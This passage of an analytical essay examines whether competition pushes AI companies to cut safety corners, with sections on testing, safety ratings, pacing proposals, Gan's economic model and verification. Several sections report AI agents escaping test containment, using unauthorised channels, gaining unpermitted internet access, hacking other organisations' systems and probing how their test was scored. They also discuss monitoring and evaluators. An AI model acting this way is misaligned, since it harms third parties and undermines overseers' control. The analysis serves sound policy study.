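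Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the pressure from rivals, because it is a more sympathetic excuse for taking risks than wanting to make money. OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more cautious competitors at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This implies that cautious companies are at a disadvantage now. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote one of the race models, says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company may support regulation for this reason, and not only out of public spirit.

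### Shorter tests and late documents

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That April, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months. Its sources, who included staff and outside testers, blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

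These people had seen the testing themselves, but they were anonymous and may have been unusually dissatisfied. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation could speed up tests made of thousands of separate questions, because a computer can run them all at once, but it is less likely to speed up the search for a weakness that a person discovers only after weeks of learning how a model behaves.

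Testing less often can also be an improvement. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements to a model, instead of three. Anthropic says the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. An outsider who saw only the new interval might have thought the company was rushing.

Some companies have released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests. In 2025 Google published the document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after launch. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it argued was not a frontier model. Hurry could explain all three cases, but a company might also have finished its tests and given the writing a low priority. Google had also labelled its first release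 experimental. Late publication is a real loss because outsiders can't check the tests in time, but it doesn't show that the tests were poor.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). If companies begin to publish safety documents more punctually, regulation may be the reason, even while competition grows.

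### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Business Standard, the agents had communicated through unauthorised channels and gained internet access they were not meant to have. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models because the test was supposed to measure the most they could do.

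Haste is a plausible cause, since a company in a hurry might well check its containment less carefully, but the reviews published in August do not settle the question. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. This helps explain why the agents attacked, but it leaves open why the containment failed and whether a company without rivals would have built it better.

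Anthropic found a similar problem that month when it reviewed its own tests and identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The two competitors' similar mistakes may have a shared cause. Competition is one possibility, and another is that both companies underestimated how good their models had become at hacking. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Separating the two explanations would require a developer with equally capable models and no close rivals, and there isn't one.

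On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. It promised stronger monitoring and safeguards earlier in a model's development, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Staff had to pause some of their work until it met the new requirements. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore do about 83 percent (1 ÷ 1.2) as much of the monitored work as before.

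OpenAI accepted slower work during a close race, which counts against the view that competition always makes AI companies less safe. It did so after a public failure, and while it worried that its next model, Astra, might reach a critical level of hacking ability. The company says the changes were not only a response to that failure. Its decision suggests that failures and dangerous abilities can outweigh competitive pressure, more than it suggests that competition improves safety.

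The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) provides the most recent independent ratings. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. They considered evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident or what followed.

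| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | No |

Of the eight companies rated both times, four were rated lower the second time, three the same and one higher. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling the most advanced systems, was a D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민,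 2026) reports that the institute worries such changes will press other companies to lower their standards.

The grades partly measure openness. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that four companies did not answer the institute's survey. All five that did answer finished above them. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and a company with good private practices that ignored it would probably score badly. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised, though a company could take safety seriously and disagree with that statement. Mistral says the index does not suit its open models.

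The decline since winter is also hard to interpret, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. A company's grade could fall even if its conduct hadn't changed. All nine companies compete with one another, yet their grades range from C+ to F. Competition alone can't explain that spread, so management, money and national rules must matter as well.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the industry, finds more safety tests, more organisations with policies on responsible AI, and government safety institutes in more countries, but concludes that none of this is keeping pace with deployment.

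### Two resignations

Jon Benton quit Anthropic around the end of August and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Jacob Coxon, a scientist, resigned from the company in early September and warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", Business Standard reported.

Both had seen from the inside how Anthropic divides its time and money, but they knew much less about other companies. Two people also can't represent thousands of employees, and someone who leaves over safety is more likely to speak publicly than someone who leaves for a better salary. Only Coxon's quoted warning is about racing. Even without competition, a company can underinvest in safety because its managers think the danger is small.

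Both came from Anthropic, the company with the highest safety rating. It probably attracts people who care more about the risks and are quicker to object. The ratings could also miss problems that staff can see.

### When customers and courts reward safety

The usual argument for competition is that companies with safer products win customers. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined when this holds for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers, courts and regulators can all make carelessness expensive. But customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and they have less reason to pay for it if the harm would fall on others. If these incentives are too weak, companies may each invest less in safety than they would all prefer.

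Askell and her co-authors then argue that companies should find it easier to cooperate if they trust one another and expect large benefits from acting together. It also helps if a company loses little by acting responsibly alone and gains little by exploiting the others' restraint, and if everyone would suffer badly without cooperation. Anthropic's explanation for its new policy is mostly about what a company loses by being careful alone.

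Liability works best for accidents that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 10 to 2 percent. It saves an expected $8 million, so a company that must pay for the damage will buy it. Now suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 to 0.5 percent. The expected benefit to society is $5 billion. But a company worth $200 billion cannot lose more than it has, so it would save only an expected $1 billion and will not buy the precaution.

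Insurers could help prevent smaller accidents by charging careless companies more, but neither they nor the developer could cover a trillion-dollar disaster. Insurers may also prefer not to cover AI risks at all. The Financial Times reported that in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute. In August 2025 the parents of a Californian teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide, and a week later the company announced that it would introduce parental controls. It may already have been working on them, and the publicity could have mattered as much as the threat of damages. In such cases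 a court can identify the victim, the product and the company, but nobody could sue after losing control of a superintelligence.

Customers have pushed companies both toward and away from safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people excessively. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in trials liked it. Other users then complained loudly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

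A customer may demand fewer safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If a less cautious company can take over such a contract, competition puts the company that refused at a disadvantage.

### Copying a rival's precautions

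Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which a careful developer at the frontier sets standards that others feel obliged to match. The best example is its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three linked dangerous abilities to safeguards that a developer should have ready.

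The order in which the companies adopted safety policies is consistent with the others copying Anthropic, but they had other reasons to act. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry. Anthropic may have shown that a company could adopt such a policy without losing business, while governments and researchers made it awkward not to have one.

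Companies can also copy each other in weakening precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on what its rivals do, and ten months later Anthropic did the same with its pledge to pause. If companies adopt a precaution because they don't want to look worse than their rivals, they may drop it once one of the leaders does.

A clearer case of copying came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do this too, according to Business Standard. Altman accepted his competitor's proposal by name, so there is little doubt where the idea came from, but his statement is only a promise to admit evaluators.

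Similar documents are weaker evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that this echoed Anthropic's use of a written constitution. Zvi compared the texts more closely in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and thought the contrast had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still relies on rules while Anthropic emphasises character. OpenAI had also published its first Model Spec more than two years before the October 2026 change.

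Public rankings may encourage companies to share more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its winter 2025 edition. A company that sees its competitors gain credit for answering has a reason to join them. However, the institute is reporting its own success, and answering a survey is much easier for a company than delaying a model.

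Cost probably limits how far AI companies copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic has committed to matching a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, and the commitment doesn't require the company to delay. Competition may therefore spread precautions that are inexpensive or make a product more attractive, but do little to spread those that slow a company down.

### Rivals as inspectors

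Competitors have the skill to test one another's models and a motive to find faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

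Elon Musk has proposed that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard. Suppose a developer finds 60 percent of the serious flaws in its model, and a rival independently finds 60 percent of those that remain. Together they miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), whereas the developer alone would miss 40 percent. The improvement would be smaller if both companies used the same methods and overlooked the same flaws.

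The rival would also see a new model before the public did, and could use what it learned to speed up its own work. It might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or understate one in the hope of similar treatment. An independent evaluator would avoid some of these conflicts.

A single developer would have no such rival, which is part of the case against replacing the race with one project. Its staff would find it harder to leave for a more careful employer, and customers and governments would have nothing to compare its claims with. OpenAI has an obvious interest in arguing that competition limits the concentration of power, but that interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

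Monopolies can be careless too. The Soviet nuclear industry had no commercial competitors. Its engineers discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly increase its power, and the industry still hadn't corrected the fault when a reactor of that type exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. A competitor might have exposed the problem, but so might an independent regulator or a free press. The example therefore shows that removing competition does not make a developer safe, but is weaker evidence that adding competition would.

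### Experiments and games

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that change together in real companies, because the experimenter alters one thing at a time. Manfred Milinski and colleagues used this method to study shared risk in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's payments reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, everyone risked losing all of it.

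Ten groups played at each level of risk. A student who paid a fair share gave up €20.

| Risk of losing everything if the group fell short | Left after paying a fair share | Expected amount after paying nothing, if the group fell short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Higher risk made the students cooperate more, as it does for companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. But even at 90 percent risk, half the groups missed the target, though reaching it would have left everyone much better off. Knowing that disaster was likely was not enough, because each student could still hope that the others would pay.

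The experiment was about climate change and had no prize for finishing first. Such a prize would probably make cooperation harder. The students also knew the exact risk and the exact amount needed to prevent it, while AI companies know neither and disagree about both.

Role-playing games resemble the AI race more closely than experiments do, but they lack an experiment's controls. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, choose which technologies to develop and negotiate with one another, while facilitators decide the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They report that races tended to destabilise the game's world and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached agreements but found them hard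 to maintain.

These are the facilitators' observations, and no comparison group played the same game without competition. The designers also decided in advance how dangerous AI would be and how much a lead was worth, so the results partly reflect their assumptions. The games are more useful for discovering moves that a formal model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's technology during a negotiation.

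Students and players don't make decisions the way a company does. A chief executive answers to a board and investors, depends on thousands of staff who may object or leave, and can change course over months as new evidence arrives. These differences could make a company more careful than a player who has one afternoon to win. But a company could also be less careful, because it may lose customers and its best researchers if it stops, while a player loses nothing real.

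## Whether competing companies can slow down together

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI warned against AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also retained the promise in Altman's draft that if a careful project came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

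The clause works best when one project is clearly ahead. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level. If both had made this promise, and each thought the other likely to succeed within two years, each would have to abandon its own project to help the other. If Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no other project can get there before OpenAI.

The promise seems to have little influence on OpenAI's current plans. OpenAI does not mention it in its statement of 30 November 2026, and instead proposes that developers keep competing under common safety standards.

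### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The July letter from AI company staff said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, but left open whether companies could do it together.

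Both leading companies have independently paused some work. OpenAI delayed part of its frontier training in August while it rewrote its safety rules. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained internet access without permission, according to Business Standard. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

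Both companies stayed at the frontier despite these pauses. OpenAI's November models matched Anthropic's on one index of combined tests two months after the September pause. This is only weak evidence that pausing does little to set a company back, since OpenAI may have done much of the work on those models before the pause.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought an extra year or two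 for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wanted each company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman agreed on the need to control the pace of frontier AI development, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators was the only specific commitment among the rivals' replies.

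Trump did sign a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an independent auditor. A committee of each company's board would oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, although its text says that turning these steps into law may make sense later.

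### What Anthropic postponed

The most detailed proposals came on 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, and so on how much time they take, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, its learned parameters, from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic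 will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. However, Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for part of the lost time.

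Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but researchers can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The wait also gives people time to study the new model before they use it to help design another.

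The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every six weeks, roughly the pace at which Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October. A 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for a third of the time. With a 75-day wait, researchers would always be one or two models behind.

### The law Amodei wants

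A wait of about that length is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to write into law for companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and before they release it. They would also have to publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to society.
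- Every company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

Amodei also considered limiting the pace by capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. He prefers limits based on what the AI can do, with a regulator choosing the thresholds. Computing power would be easier to measure, but a cap on it would restrict even companies with excellent precautions. Thresholds reward good precautions, provided that the regulator can tell whether they are good.

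Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. In January he agreed that a pause joined by every competitor would be better for the world. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because a slowdown only gives developers more time, and Amodei's case depends on their using it to make AI safe.

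### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence and let developers pass each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. He called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

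The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the technical case for it on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, or log-perplexity, where lower values mean better predictions.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared around that level |
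|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and at 0.76 about 47 percent. That modest improvement accompanied the change from a chatbot to a system that solves open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He thinks that as early as 2027, AI could improve pretraining faster than alignment and monitoring can keep up.

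He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none will exceed until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal includes no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

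Perplexity has a serious weakness as a limit because it covers only pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its perplexity score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

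Scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, which rivals cannot use, and companies divide text into tokens differently. An independent body could keep a secret set of test texts, but it would have to prevent companies from training on them.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Some text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would not reach zero. Improving from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the remaining gap if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only 17 percent of it if that score were 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the minimum to bring larger increases in intelligence, so a limit that looked cautious could be much too loose.

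Despite these problems, perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power. A company that finds a more efficient training method can build a better model with the same chips. A limit on chips would miss this, but the improvement would lower the model's perplexity. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, which could detect some of what perplexity misses.

### Gan's model of a common speed rule

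Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares what happens when three companies race and when they obey a common rule. In both cases, the companies go through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gives a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes later models less dangerous. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three.

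The model measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent risk means that H is about 1.39. Suppose that finishing a month later would reduce H by an amount *V* if all three companies did it. If only one does, H falls by V/3, because the other two remain as dangerous as before. The one that delays also receives its profits later, which costs it 0.25 percent of their value, and becomes less likely to win the leading position in the market, which costs it another 2.5 percent. It will accept the delay only if

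V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, which means V ≥ 8.25%.

A common rule delays all three companies equally, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Another month of delay is then worth accepting if V is at least 0.25 percent, a minimum 33 times lower than when the companies race. When *N* companies race, the minimum V is Nr + κπ(N − 1), where *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds. Gan sets π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075. This value of κ gives a company one year ahead of two level rivals a 55 percent chance of winning, instead of the 33 percent it would have if all three were level.

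| What the three companies do | Computing used for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% at the other two | About 20 months for the other two | 57% |
| All follow a rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All follow the common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

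A share of 0.06 percent eventually amounts to a lot of computing power, because the companies' total supply doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much, so 0.06 percent of it is more than their entire original supply. Smaller cuts achieve little for the same reason. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent adds only four months.

One company's restraint achieves little because two-thirds of the danger comes from its rivals. If it made its own system perfectly safe and its rivals continued at the same speed, the risk would still be about 60 percent. In the model, the rivals slow down somewhat because each has one serious competitor instead of two, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If the market prize were smaller compared with the rest of a company's value, rivals could respond to mild restraint by speeding up.

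Anthropic's delay is small on this scale. The risk would fall from 75 to about 72 percent if all three companies finished six weeks later, and to about 74 percent if only one did. These are rough calculations from Gan's figures, with the delay modeled as slightly slower research throughout the period.

Full openness would slow the companies even without a common speed rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, each discovery would move all three forward equally. No company could get ahead, so going faster would no longer improve its chance of winning. A company that sped up would also make every rival's system more dangerous, and would itself bear the full effect of that added danger. Each would then have reason to choose the same pace as under the common rule.

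This openness differs from that in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams learn how capable their rivals are but not how to match them. In practice, publication would fall short of Gan's ideal. A company that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and any research kept private would bring back some of the competition. Rivals abroad could also read the findings. The hazard in the model comes from misaligned AI, so the model leaves out the danger that criminals would use what the companies published.

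The White House accord does not slow the race in the model, because each company gains as much from speed as it did before signing. Its audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to devote more computing power to safety. Gan tests this by raising the share that every company devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The racing companies respond by putting all their other computing power into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common speed rule to the same safety share lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

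### How far to trust those numbers

Gan assumed the inputs to show how the incentives work. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are judgments rather than measurements, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing to research, then set κ so that they would choose to do so. His finding that competition explains most of their haste follows largely from how he set κ.

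A common rule is less valuable when the starting risk is lower. If racing carried a 25 percent risk, the rule would reduce it to about 4 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. When the risk from racing is below about 12 percent, Gan's assumption about how much computing racing companies use no longer fits the model.

The benefit of delay also depends on steady progress in safety research. Without any progress, racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to, because delay would only mean spending longer with dangerous systems. The model supports the claim that a binding common rule can do much more than one company's restraint, but its 69-month figure is not a recommended timetable.

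### Catching a company that cheats

A limit on how fast companies develop AI gives each of them a new reason to cheat, because a company that secretly goes faster gains a lead if the others comply. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can hold back together only if they would discover each other's hidden progress quickly enough.

Anthropic's delay shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify a slowdown. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic told prospective investors in an October filing that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The public still cannot check how long the delay was or whether Anthropic had any other reason for it.

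The 14-day wait would be harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Some safety work also makes a model better at research, so a company might classify that work as safety in good faith and still speed up its next model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would give companies more to gain from counting borderline work as safety research.

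Embedded evaluators are the main answer to the problem of checking whether companies have slowed down. Amodei notes that bank supervisors already work inside the banks they oversee. An evaluator with access to computing records could see when a large training run began and which models helped with it, and could ask staff whether the records were complete. Written reports offer less protection. Zvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

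He also thinks AI companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access. They have let evaluators in and done useful work with them, but they have trade secrets to protect, and supervising evaluators is expensive and inconvenient. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show how this can keep information from the public. If evaluators can report only whether a company is obeying a rule, outsiders have to trust them, so a company should not be able to replace an evaluator who reports a breach.

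### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they supply. A joint decision to delay better models could be seen as such an agreement. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's main carmakers, accusing them of using a cooperative research agreement to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. Their agreement was supposed to serve the public, as an AI safety standard would be, and AI companies could similarly use such a standard to postpone expensive improvements or keep out a new competitor.

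Gan distinguishes limits on research speed from agreements about prices or output. He cites Justice Department guidance for weighing the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition. He also cites a law firm's warning that the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise competition concerns. His model does not show that an exemption would be harmless, because it leaves out prices and does not measure what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

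A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would avoid most of this problem, since companies obeying it would not need an agreement with their rivals. This is an advantage of Amodei's approach over OpenAI's, which asks developers to commit to common limits without explaining what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke them.

### Developers outside the deal

An agreement restrains only the companies that join it, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence did not sign the White House accord. If the leaders dropped to half speed, an outsider six months behind that kept its pace would catch up in a year. In Gan's model, going from three racing companies to four raises the risk from 75 to 81 percent.

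A national law would cover American outsiders as soon as they approached the frontier, and the cost of computing limits how many can get that close. It would not bind foreign developers, so opponents of a slowdown argue that China would overtake the United States. Amodei replies that American companies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, although he says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He wants tighter controls on chips and distillation to protect that lead, which could absorb a six-week delay but not a rule that stretched 18 months to 69.

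### Protection from rivals

Leading companies could also want rules because rules would protect them from smaller competitors, which can less easily afford auditors and lawyers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's senior lobbyists promised revisions, including to the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

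The November proposals fit this accusation less well. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A company looking for protection would probably prefer one national standard and immunity from lawsuits. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public.

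Anthropic may still have gained from announcing its delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. But a major stock index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic had also kept its products on schedule, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay.

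Who benefits also depends on the kind of limit. A fixed ceiling on ability lets followers catch up while the leader waits, so a leader that proposes one gives up part of its advantage. If a rule instead slows every company in proportion, they stay in the same order and followers take longer to reach the leader's present level. OpenAI's limits would work like a ceiling until developers agreed to raise them. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI would give anything up, because its main rivals have not published comparable perplexity scores.

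## When states race, and what they can do about it

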